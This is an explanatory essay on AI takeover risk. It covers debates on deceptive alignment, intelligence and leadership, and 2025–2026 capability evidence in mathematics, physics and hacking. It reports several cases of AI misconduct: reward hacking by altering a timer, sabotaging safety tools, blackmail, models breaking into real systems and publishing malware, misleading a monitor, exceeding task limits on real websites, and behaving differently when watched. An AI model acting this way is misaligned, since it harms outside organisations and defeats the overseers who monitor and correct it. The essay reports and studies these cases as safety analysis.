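Christiano called the idea speculative but plausible. In 2022 he gave a 25 per cent chance that it would become a serious problem soon enough to matter and would resist simple fixes. Which goals training would produce was, in his view, a messy empirical question, and he expected to learn much more within five to ten years.

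Edelman also found the scenario plausible but gave reasons to doubt it. An AI that directly wants the short-term result can learn from thousands of tasks what works, while one with a hidden goal has to reason its way to good behaviour each time, so it may score slightly worse and lose out in training. If an AI kept its goals in a separate component, developers might also be able to discourage long-term goals there. Most importantly, he and Barak argue that AI with long-term goals could take over only if it outclassed everything else, which would require almost every powerful system to turn out deceptive.

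Christiano agreed that inconsistent deception was more likely and much less dangerous, but he pointed out that people might not be able to tell which systems were deceptive. The two explanations could also combine. If AI that wanted only high scores tampered so often that it was useless, developers who kept the best-behaved systems might be choosing the deceptive ones.

Another reason for doubt is that developers start with a model trained on human writing, rather than picking an AI's goals at random from all possible goals. Human writing contains many examples of people being honest and accepting correction, and later training might never move the AI far from these. But human writing also contains many examples of liars and tyrants.

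### What AI models did in 2025 and 2026

AI models already tamper with measurements. In 2025 the testing organisation METR asked OpenAI's o3 model to make a program run faster, and the model altered the timer so that the program always appeared fast. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what it is meant to measure. Anthropic has since found that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

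Learning to cheat on one kind of task can also change a model's other behaviour. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an Anthropic experiment, published in November 2025, on a model that had learned to cheat in real coding environments from Claude's development. The model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools without being trained to. This seems to count against Barak and Edelman's argument, because the coding tasks didn't reward sabotage. But the model was experimental, and sabotage doesn't necessarily come from a lasting goal.

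Anthropic has suggested a simpler explanation for some power-seeking behaviour. In earlier tests, Claude tried to blackmail people. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company traced this to internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself. If so, the model was imitating a familiar story, and neither of Christiano's explanations is needed. Anthropic says newer models no longer behave this way, but its 2026 case studies of other failures include agents altering records and hiding a code change. In some of these cases, Anthropic says, a model acted against its user's instructions for reasons of its own, such as protecting another model.

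The most serious incidents happened on the real internet. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, needed a phone number to register an email address, so it looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use credentials for online payment services. When that failed, it found a free email provider. It then uploaded malicious software to a public library of Python code, and 15 systems installed it.

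Mythos 5 tried to get money without being told to, because money would help with the exercise. This is the reasoning behind instrumental convergence on a very small scale. However, Anthropic found no evidence in any of the incidents that the models had goals beyond the exercise, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight. That fits Barak and Edelman's picture of AI that pursues only its current objective. Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so the incidents also show how much harm such an AI can do in a day.

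Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as a simulation despite strong evidence that they were real, and this reasoning would have misled one of Anthropic's monitors. When Anthropic questioned the model afterwards, it admitted possible harm more readily if told that no outsider would see its answers. Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

The failures varied from model to model, which supports Edelman's point about consistency. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models did so roughly 30 per cent of the time. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents of similar severity. METR has agreed to investigate the four cases independently.

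Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers milder behaviour. Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should have stopped, used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 told a Philadelphia police website that it might have information about an unsolved murder. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model had been assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. A false tip gives an AI no power, but an AI that ignores such limits to finish a task may also ignore more important ones.

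None of this settles the argument, because Christiano expected AI to cheat on short tasks first and develop longer-term goals only after people had penalised the cheating. Much therefore depends on how developers respond to the failures. Anthropic is trying to fix or remove training tasks that reward misbehaviour, which takes away the reason to cheat. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system the company has built that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test and alerts a person. Blocking an action doesn't necessarily teach the model to hide it, but later training the model on the alarms could. Simply penalising the attempts that people notice is riskier. Cotra expects that an AI punished for a failed attempt to seize control would probably become more patient and calculating.

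The lack of visible long-term goals is only weak evidence that models have none, since a deceptively aligned model would try to hide them. Tests may also become less informative. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's warning that AI systems can recognise when people are testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants.

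### Christiano's estimates in 2022 and 2026

In his 2022 comments, Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover at about 10 to 20 per cent, "depending on what we are measuring", but did not say by when. His estimate was lower than many pessimists' partly because he thought researchers had yet to try many promising ways to prevent one.

He sounded far more alarmed in November 2026, when he gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto hosted by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes him as saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". In the takeover he describes, a person trying to stop the AI systems would be as helpless as an ordinary citizen trying to stop the US military. He considers a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hopes governments will slow development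 and make a takeover less likely, but thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high.

The following week, Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, asked Christiano about the next 6 to 12 months. Christiano said the risk over the next year looked more like 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and significantly more than 10 per cent if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if development does not slow. Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he was speaking as a private citizen.

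Christiano's 2022 estimate of 10 or 20 per cent is not directly comparable with his newer figure of 50 per cent, because the first covered takeover at any time, while the second covers only three years and assumes development at full speed. His one-year figure is easier to compare. He now puts the risk in a single year at about the low end of his earlier estimate for the whole future, so he has clearly become much more worried.

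His reasons concern the speed of AI progress at least as much as AI's goals. Constantin reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems produced in about a month. Those results are good evidence that very capable AI may arrive soon, but they don't show whether it will seek power. According to Patel, Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach is more likely than not to keep a superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI will solve the remaining problems while its own capabilities are rapidly increasing.

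## Does intelligence help as much with leadership and strategy as with science?

AI is more likely to solve alignment in time if extra intelligence helps it more with research than with gaining power. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each generation of AI closes a quarter of the original gap with the best scientists, but only a tenth of the original gap with the best political and business strategists. AI would catch up with the scientists after four generations and with the strategists after ten. During the six generations in between, it could do excellent alignment research, and the best human strategists would still be able to outthink it in a struggle for power. If both gaps closed at the same rate, there would be no such period.

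The six generations might still be dangerous, because hacking and weapons research have more in common with science than with leadership.

Barak and Edelman think intelligence helps less with strategy than with science. They point out that human leaders' test scores are good but not exceptional, and that complex systems are hard to predict far ahead. Ngo reached a related conclusion by comparing humans with chimpanzees.

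### The test scores of Swedish leaders

For decades Sweden tested nearly all its young men for military service, and researchers can link the results to the men's later careers. *Who Becomes A Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) does this for local politicians and members of parliament, to examine whether a democracy can attract competent leaders who also represent the whole population. *Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) covers business leaders, using data on 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010.

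The men took the tests at 18, before they had much education or leadership experience. A cognitive test measured inductive reasoning, verbal comprehension, spatial ability and technical comprehension. A psychologist also interviewed each man and rated him higher for initiative, persistence, emotional stability, an outgoing character and willingness to take responsibility, but not for a strong desire to serve in the army.

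Scores run from 1 to 9, with a mean of about 5 and a standard deviation of about 2. The standard deviation measures how widely the scores are spread. On a bell curve, about one person in six is more than one standard deviation above the mean, and about one in 740 is more than three standard deviations above it.

The average cognitive scores look like this:

| Group | Dal Bó and colleagues | Adams and colleagues |
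|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 7.5 |
| Engineers | – | 7.1 |
| Economists | 7.0 | – |
| Lawyers | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| CEOs of the largest firms | 6.7 | 7.2 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | – |
| Mayors | 6.2 | – |
| CEOs of the smallest firms | 5.8 | 6.0 |

The two columns define firm size differently. In the first, the largest firms have at least 250 employees and the smallest have 10 to 24. In the second, the largest have more than 10 billion kronor (about $1.3 billion) in assets and the smallest have less than 100 million. The first column also counts judges as lawyers.

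Barak and Edelman use the figures in the first column, which put doctors 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, large-firm CEOs 0.85 and mayors 0.6. They argue that if leading a company or a country depended mainly on processing a lot of information quickly, leaders should come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above the mean. But the people who make the longest-term decisions score lower than doctors and lawyers. The large-firm CEOs also earned about three times as much as the doctors, and Barak and Edelman think it implausible that companies would pay so much and still overlook smarter candidates who could do the job better.

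The second column makes the contrast less clear. The CEOs of Sweden's largest firms scored slightly higher than engineers and well above lawyers. They scored a little lower than engineers and lawyers who earned as much as they did, so some of the contrast remains.

CEOs stood out more in the interview, where those at the largest firms averaged 7.4, compared with 6.4 for doctors and 5.9 for engineers. Adams and colleagues found that the interview rating counted for nearly twice as much as the cognitive score in predicting who would become a CEO. So leadership seems to draw heavily on qualities the cognitive test doesn't measure, although it is unclear what an AI's equivalent of an outgoing character would be.

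### How much would intelligence have to matter to produce these scores?

In the comments on Barak and Edelman's essay, Christiano called this its weakest point and said that "you basically can't get any juice out of this data". He pointed out that competent CEOs are quite smart, even if they don't have the highest scores in the country. Different cognitive abilities correlate only modestly, so the person who is best at one is rarely best at the others. CEOs also rely on a great deal of experience, and companies don't always choose the best candidate.

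A simple calculation illustrates the point. Suppose that leaders are the top 1 in 1,000 people by leadership performance. On a bell curve, the people above that cut-off average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean in performance. Their average cognitive score depends on how closely performance and score go together, which statisticians measure with a correlation (0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one):

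average score of leaders = correlation × average performance of leaders

If the correlation were 1, leaders' scores would also average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean, roughly as Barak and Edelman would expect. If it were 0.25, leaders' scores would average 0.25 × 3.37 = 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, close to the 0.85 average for the large-firm CEOs in Barak and Edelman's table.

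Even a correlation of 0.25 would give very intelligent people a large advantage in the competition to lead. In this model, someone with a cognitive score three standard deviations above the mean has about 8 chances in 1,000 of being in the top group, compared with about 0.7 in 1,000 for someone with an average score, which makes the first person eleven times as likely to get there. Leaders as a group still have unremarkable scores because so few people score that high.

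The largest firms in the other dataset give almost the same answer. Of the nearly 1.3 million men, 148 ran a firm that big. If they were the 148 best performers, their performance would average about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean. Their cognitive scores averaged 1.04 standard deviations above the mean, which implies a correlation of about 0.27 between cognitive scores and performance.

These calculations assume that the best leaders get the jobs. If boards often choose badly, intelligence could matter more than the scores suggest. Suppose a board's opinion of a candidate correlates only 0.5 with how well the candidate would perform, and the board notices intelligence only through its effect on performance. The chosen leaders would then average about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean in performance, and intelligence would have to correlate about 0.5 with performance to produce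 the scores in the table. But boards may also be impressed by degrees from good universities, so leaders could have high scores even if intelligence didn't help them lead.

Doctors' IQ scores have a similar problem. Medical schools select students largely for academic ability, so a high average among doctors is partly a result of that selection and doesn't show how much another ten points would improve a doctor's decisions.

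Evidence about differences among CEOs avoids some of these difficulties. Adams and colleagues found that CEOs with higher cognitive ability scores tended to run larger firms and earn more. Among CEOs with the same interview rating and height, one extra standard deviation of cognitive ability went with about 13 per cent more pay. To check whether very high intelligence might be a handicap, the researchers also divided the top scorers into four groups that each contained about 1 per cent of the population. Except among the very lowest scorers, each equal increase in ability went with roughly the same percentage increase in pay. So there is no sign of diminishing returns within the human range, at least in pay.

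However, cognitive ability, interview rating and height together explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in firm size and about a tenth of the very large pay gap between large-firm CEOs and the rest of the population. For every large-firm CEO, more than a hundred male managers had a better combination of the three than the median large-firm CEO but never ran a large firm during the seven years of the study.

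Pay and firm size are also imperfect measures of how well someone leads. Adams and colleagues found that, among CEOs who had moved between firms, higher cognitive ability was associated with slightly lower operating profits. They suggest that struggling firms may look for more able CEOs, which would produce this result even if intelligence helps. These data don't show how much a given firm would gain from a smarter CEO.

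Edelman agreed that the argument from CEOs might be the weakest in the essay. He said that good evidence about how intelligence affects long-term planning in complex systems is very hard to find, and that this was a major source of his uncertainty about their whole thesis. He added that a human CEO with AI advisers might gain everything that a more intelligent CEO would.

The Swedish scores are therefore consistent with a real but modest benefit from intelligence within the human range, but they are a poor guide to minds outside it. If each extra standard deviation of intelligence kept adding a quarter of a standard deviation to leadership performance, a mind 20 standard deviations above the human mean would lead better than all but about one person in 3.5 million. However, there is no evidence that the relationship continues that far, and human standard deviations may not be a meaningful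 unit for AI.

### How far ahead can a strategist see?

Barak and Edelman's other argument is that complex systems become unpredictable, which limits how much any mind can gain from long-term planning. This argument doesn't depend on human test scores.

The main example is weather. A detailed computer model forecasts the next few days much better than a rule of thumb does. But for a date months away, it does hardly better than the average for the time of year, because small errors in measuring today's weather grow until the forecast is unreliable.

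Extra skill helps a forecaster less and less. Suppose, using invented numbers, that errors double every two days and a forecast becomes useless when its error has grown a thousandfold. The forecast is then useful for about 20 days. If the initial measurements are a thousand times more accurate, the errors take another 20 days to become as large, so the forecast is useful for only about 40 days, and extending it to 60 requires another thousandfold improvement.

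Barak and Edelman expect the same in business and politics, where many people react to one another in ways that are hard to predict. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to focus on moderately hard questions. Simple rules can answer the easy ones, and on the hardest ones even sophisticated statistical models do no better than chance. Barak and Edelman think AI will have a similar "sweet spot", where superior information processing is most valuable, and that strategy for a company or a country is much too hard to fall within it.

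Barak went further in the comments, suggesting that simple strategies can beat very complex ones in a chaotic world. An early draft of the essay mentioned cockroaches and crocodiles as simple species that have survived for a very long time, but Edelman didn't like the example.

They also doubt that a superintelligence would be extraordinarily good at manipulating people. They write that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy knows how little an advantage in intelligence can help. But the dog example seems to support the opposite view, because the owner can offer the dog a piece of meat or shut it out of the room, and decides what it eats every day without having to persuade it.

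The general argument about prediction is much stronger. It counts against a plan that works only if forty people each react exactly as expected. But a strategist can do well over many years without predicting that far ahead.

One reason is that people make long-term plans through short pieces of thinking. A company that wants to open a factory in five years has to estimate demand, compare sites, draft contracts and look for flaws in the plan, and each of these tasks takes hours or days. An AI that excels at all of them could produce a very good plan even if it has never completed a five-year project. Christiano thought that most sophisticated planning works this way. But he considered it an important open question whether the same is true of work such as forming new concepts or coming to understand a field deeply, which may take a long time and be harder to learn from short tasks.

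Barak had a similar picture of how AI would handle long tasks. He expected a self-driving car to get from New York to Los Angeles by making many short trips from one point to the next. He also expected each step to make progress that people could understand. If people can understand each step, they might notice an AI carrying out a plan they wouldn't approve of. Christiano warned that this could change if developers train AI both to succeed and to propose steps that look acceptable, because the AI might then learn to disguise its plan.

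If long plans are chains of short steps, a small improvement in each step can greatly improve the whole plan. The researcher Carl Shulman made this point in a comment on Ngo's written case, and thought it could apply to management, strategy and persuasion as well as to programming and engineering. Cutting the error rate per step from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises the chance of completing a thousand steps without a mistake from about 4 in 100,000 to 37 per cent. But careful reasoning can't supply information about the future that nobody has.

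A strategist can also respond to events instead of predicting them. It only has to do better than its rivals, who face the same uncertainty, and small advantages add up over many decisions. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 even-money bets and has a 52 per cent chance of winning each. It can't reliably predict any single result, but it has about an 89 per cent chance of winning more bets than it loses. With only 25 bets, the chance falls to about 58 per cent.

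This suggests that intelligence should help a good deal with strategy that consists of many small decisions, such as trading, advertising or running a political campaign day by day. It should help less when a few large, irreversible decisions settle the result, such as whether to start a war. Barak and Edelman's argument fits these large decisions much better than the small ones.

Christiano also expected AI to be relatively weak at long-term planning, and he sympathised with their scepticism about stories in which an AI outwits humanity with an impossibly intricate plan. But he still thought takeover was likely enough to worry about.

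### What separates humans from chimpanzees?

Swedish conscripts probably differ much less in intelligence from one another than humans do from chimpanzees. No chimpanzee could run a company or prove a theorem, so on this larger scale something about the human mind matters enormously for both. In *Follow-ups to the Ngo/Yudkowsky conversation*, Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about what that something is, and therefore about whether an AI that becomes brilliant at one kind of task will also become brilliant at others.

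Ngo doubts that humans have a fundamentally new way of thinking, because human and chimpanzee brains are very similar and the two species separated too recently for evolution to have redesigned much. He attributes the gap between them to humans' bigger brains, the rich culture they grow up in, and many small adaptations that help them learn from one another, such as infants' attention to language and their habit of copying adults.

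Small adaptations could have had such a large effect because knowledge accumulates only if people pass it on accurately. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation makes one discovery and passes on half of what it knows. The group will never have more than two discoveries. If each generation passes on 99 per cent instead, the group can build up nearly a hundred discoveries, even though people are no better at making them.

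Barak and Edelman also emphasize culture over individual intelligence. They write that the crucial difference between Newton and Archimedes was that Newton lived later and could build on more of other people's work, not that he was smarter. In their view, individual intelligence has not been the bottleneck on human achievement since the invention of language. They therefore see no strong reason to expect AI to surpass humanity as humans surpassed other animals.

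Ngo argues that chimpanzees have fairly general intelligence, but that it did not evolve for the skills that technology and a modern economy require. He predicts that chimpanzees with the human adaptations for learning and cooperation, raised in a culture as rich as that of humans, could do manual work and perhaps operate machinery. He also predicts that a species no more intelligent than chimpanzees, but as well adapted to abstract reasoning as chimpanzees are to physical survival, would be superhuman at science.

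Ngo imagined an AI trained only to answer questions, which it did as well as a human. He thought getting it to match people at a range of real-world tasks, without training it for them, would be almost as hard as teaching chimpanzees science. If he is right, developers could build an excellent research AI that is poor at gaining power, as long as they don't train it for that.

There is little evidence to test these predictions. Ngo found the results from chimpanzees such as Washoe, who were raised in human families, "moderately impressive" but very uncertain. Researchers have raised chimpanzees this way only a handful of times, and he suspected a bias towards positive findings. He also admitted that his imaginary species of scientists was a strange thought experiment that might not add much.

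According to Ngo, Yudkowsky thinks an intelligent agent has a general core of ability that it can easily apply to a wide range of tasks, which is why he compared science and seizing power to driving red and blue cars. On this view, a system that mainly memorises patterns would have to change sharply before it could reason reliably about unfamiliar fields, and the main example is the jump from apes to humans.

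Yudkowsky applied this to AI that only answers questions. He wrote that an AI that produces plans for other people to carry out becomes an agent as soon as somebody connects its outputs to a motor, so a planner and an agent can hardly think very differently. He asked what restricted set of questions would be enough to save the world without requiring dangerously general machinery inside the AI. His side of the argument is hard to assess because he said he had a more detailed picture of what the language models of the time lacked, but didn't want to describe it accurately in public in case that helped people build more powerful AI.

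Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher who commented on Ngo's draft, made an objection that doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's unpublished reasons. Predicting the world and influencing it seemed to her much more alike than surviving among chimpanzees and doing science. For example, a question-answering AI that can predict how voters will react to a speech already has much of what it needs to write a persuasive one. Ngo replied that even if she was right, her point wasn't enough to support a position as strong as Yudkowsky's.

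Barnes's objection seems right about skills such as persuasion, where a good prediction is almost a plan. It is less convincing about skills that take practice, such as keeping a large organisation running during a crisis. So developers may be able to give an AI scientific ability without giving it every skill a takeover would require, but it would probably still gain some of them.

Human history doesn't decide between Ngo and Yudkowsky either. If Ngo is right that evolution hardly shaped human minds for science, then the discovery of quantum mechanics supports Yudkowsky, because it shows how far an ability can transfer to tasks it did not evolve for. But the discovery took thousands of years and the accumulated work of many people, as Ngo's emphasis on culture would predict. Developers train AI on human writing from the beginning, so it starts with that accumulated work. Ngo concluded that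 later systems won't get the kind of sudden boost from culture that humans had.

Much then depends on how easily developers can train an AI for strategy directly. Ngo expected this to be slow because real-world feedback takes years to arrive and artificial environments rich enough to replace it are hard to build. Yudkowsky disagreed about the environments. He argued that setting a hard problem usually takes less effort than solving it, so he expected developers to find it easier to make simulations more challenging than to build an AI that could master them.

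Yudkowsky's argument works well for games and puzzles, where the designer decides the rules. It works less well for a company or a war, because the designer of the simulation has to know how real customers, soldiers and officials would behave. If the simulated customers are too easy to fool, an AI can learn a winning strategy that fails with real ones.

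## Which tasks have AI systems mastered first?

By late 2026, AI was furthest ahead of people on problems whose answers are quick to check. But it had also become very good at breaking into computers and fairly good at changing people's minds, so it did not simply master science before the skills useful for gaining power.

### Open problems in mathematics

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The proof has 17 million lines, probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written. The next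 day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had confirmed every step.

Claude had help with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge chose the direction of the search, starting in a simpler setting and then moving to one that might let him combine two ideas. He says Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. Mathematicians are also working through a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI, so people may have been able to solve the problem without it.

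The proof is much easier to check than to understand. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

The Riemann hypothesis was one of many open problems resolved that year. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so fast computer searches for counterexamples don't explain the increase.

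AI still fails at most of the hard problems people give it. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, after trying about 4,000. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 and special cases of another 27 per cent. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which they very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. OpenAI supplied a complete Lean certificate for 42 per cent of the results. Within days it withdrew three proofs, and 14 others needed repairs.

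A success rate of about 9 per cent is excellent here because mathematicians can keep the successes and discard the rest. A chief executive whose big decisions succeeded that rarely would soon ruin the company. So AI can look brilliant in a field where answers are easy to check while being right much less often than a strategist would need to be.

### Calculations in physics

Physicists have also tested AI on research calculations. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists, on topics from fluid flow to black holes. The answers are easy to verify but hard to guess, and the team converted them to numbers so that a program could grade them. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and an expert in a neighbouring field considerably longer.

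The AI agents got no hints. They could write and run programs, and on one version of the test they could also search the web. Each agent attempted each version once.

| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra cost less than $3 per problem. The specialists rechecked several more of its answers that had seemed wrong, and found that the model was right and their own solutions contained errors. Most agents did nearly as well without web search, even though many problems depend on formulas from particular papers, so the agents had probably memorised much of the literature.

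Some of the weaker models made mistakes that an expert would have spotted. One problem required adapting a black-hole calculation from five dimensions to four, and two models used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

The problems are what physicists call "turn-the-crank" research, where someone applies known techniques to a slightly new case. Chandra and colleagues point out that before doing such a calculation, a physicist must decide which theory to study, which question to ask and how to turn it into mathematics. In their experience, agents are poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the original proves too hard, and when asked to invent problems, they dwell on details that people find dull. Chandra and colleagues didn't measure this and acknowledge that others may have had different experiences, but these weaknesses might explain why AI agents had not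 yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own.

Scientific work involves both quick and slow feedback. A physicist can check a calculation the same day, but may need years to find out whether the question was worth asking. If AI systems master tasks with quick feedback first, they could far surpass people at calculation and still need people to judge which questions are worth asking.

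### Breaking into company networks

Hacking also gives quick feedback, because an intruder usually knows at once whether an attempt has worked. But a successful hack, unlike a proof of a theorem, gives the intruder power over somebody else's property.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. It was only in April that Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

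GPT-6.2 Astra hacked the network in all 12 of its attempts, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the conditions favoured the attacker: AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, a setup error gave the models a head start, and no security team was watching. A real company's staff might have noticed the intruder and responded.

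Even so, this result is the hardest to reconcile with the hope that AI will master science long before it can do anything useful for gaining power. The model that came close to a perfect score in physics also broke into the network. It would still need other skills to keep what it gained, but it could do a lot of damage without being a great leader.

### Long projects, businesses and persuasion

AI can now work on some projects for weeks. To find the limits of AI coding, METR and the research group Epoch AI built MirrorCode, a test in which an AI must rebuild existing programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. By July 2026 the best model scored 56 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

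A long coding project of this kind is still far easier to judge than running a company. The goal stays the same, the original program shows what the copy should do, and no competitor is trying to make the project fail.

When people use AI to make software for customers, the gains shrink between writing code and selling it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads didn't rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, review the code and find users. It is hard to say how much of the shortfall comes from the AI's weaknesses and how much from people being too busy to keep up.

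Results on business and social skills are more mixed. Most of the clearest results are from 2022 to 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then, so these results are better evidence of what AI did well early on than of what it can do now.

The shop that Claude ran in Anthropic's office in 2025 lost money at first. Claude sold some goods for less than it had paid and let staff talk it into discounts. When a customer offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15, it didn't make the sale. Newer models with better tools later made the business mostly profitable, but people could still persuade them to accept bad deals. Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to say yes. If so, some of its failures came from habit, and fixing them would not require much more intelligence.

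An earlier AI did much better at a game about gaining power. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe and negotiate in private, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. In 2022 Meta's Cicero played 40 games online, scored more than twice the human average, and ranked in the top tenth of participants who had played more than one game. Meta had built Cicero for Diplomacy, and the game's fixed rules and clear winner allowed it to learn from an enormous number of simulated games.

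Political persuasion also gives fast feedback, because researchers can ask people their opinion before and after a conversation. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 language models this way on nearly 77,000 people in the UK. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make models less accurate. Changing someone's survey answer is much easier than building a political movement, but a campaign consists partly of many conversations like these.

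The best human forecasters were still ahead of AI models in late 2025. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses questions about events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't have memorised the answers. It measures the average squared gap between a forecaster's probabilities and what happened. Lower scores are better, and answering 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. In October 2025, superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, scored 0.081 and the best model scored 0.101. At the rate models were then improving, they would match superforecasters around the end of 2026.

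Superforecasters have underestimated AI. Williams reports that they gave a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of 2026. One such surprise doesn't prove much, because events with a 10 per cent chance should happen one time in ten.

### Is there one ability behind all the scores?

If one general ability lies behind all these results, progress in mathematics should soon bring progress in strategy. To look for such an ability, researchers take many models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI, and calculate how strongly each pair of benchmarks is correlated. Then they find the main component, the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. Psychologists have long done something similar with human test scores.

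Epoch AI found a high median rank correlation, 0.73, between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean that both benchmarks rank the models in the same order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and only slightly lower, 0.68, for benchmarks of different kinds.

If 15 benchmarks all had an ordinary correlation of 0.73 with one another, the main component would account for about 75 per cent of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds one factor that accounts for 75 per cent of the variation in the actual scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which uses a larger and more varied set of benchmarks, finds that the main component accounts for about half.

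However, unrelated skills can produce the same pattern if they improve over time. Suppose a model's release date accounts for three quarters of the variation in mathematics scores and the same share in negotiation scores, and the remaining variation in one is unrelated to that in the other. The two scores would have a correlation of 0.75 across all models, but no correlation among models released on the same day. Developers could produce this result by working on each skill separately every year.

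To measure the effect of release date, *One Capability or Many?* (2026) adjusts every benchmark for it. The main factor then accounts for 59.6 per cent of the variation the benchmarks share, down from 74.5 per cent, and the benchmarks of economic usefulness still depend mainly on this factor. So release date explains some of the pattern but probably not all of it. The adjustment may also remove too much, because a real general ability would improve over time too.

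Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so raising it makes a model better at all of them. In the "contingent" world, developers have to work on each skill separately, and do so because customers want models that can do many things.

A weaker second component in Epoch AI's data is some evidence for the contingent world. Models that score high on this component are good at acting as agents but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all Claude models. Anthropic had focused on coding agents, and this didn't seem to make its models exceptional at mathematics.

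About a year later, Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic may have started to train it hard on mathematics, or its mathematics may have eventually improved as it got better in general. Benchmark scores can't show which explanation is right.

Few benchmarks measure leadership, military strategy or the ability to keep power against determined opponents. A strong correlation between coding and physics scores is only indirect evidence about skills the tests leave out.

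### How far behind are the slower fields?

It is hard to say how far one skill lags behind another, because benchmark scores don't have natural units. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that somebody who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test isn't 50 per cent better at mathematics than somebody who scores 4. The Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one number has the same problem, because its intervals, like those of an IQ scale, come from the assumptions of a statistical model.

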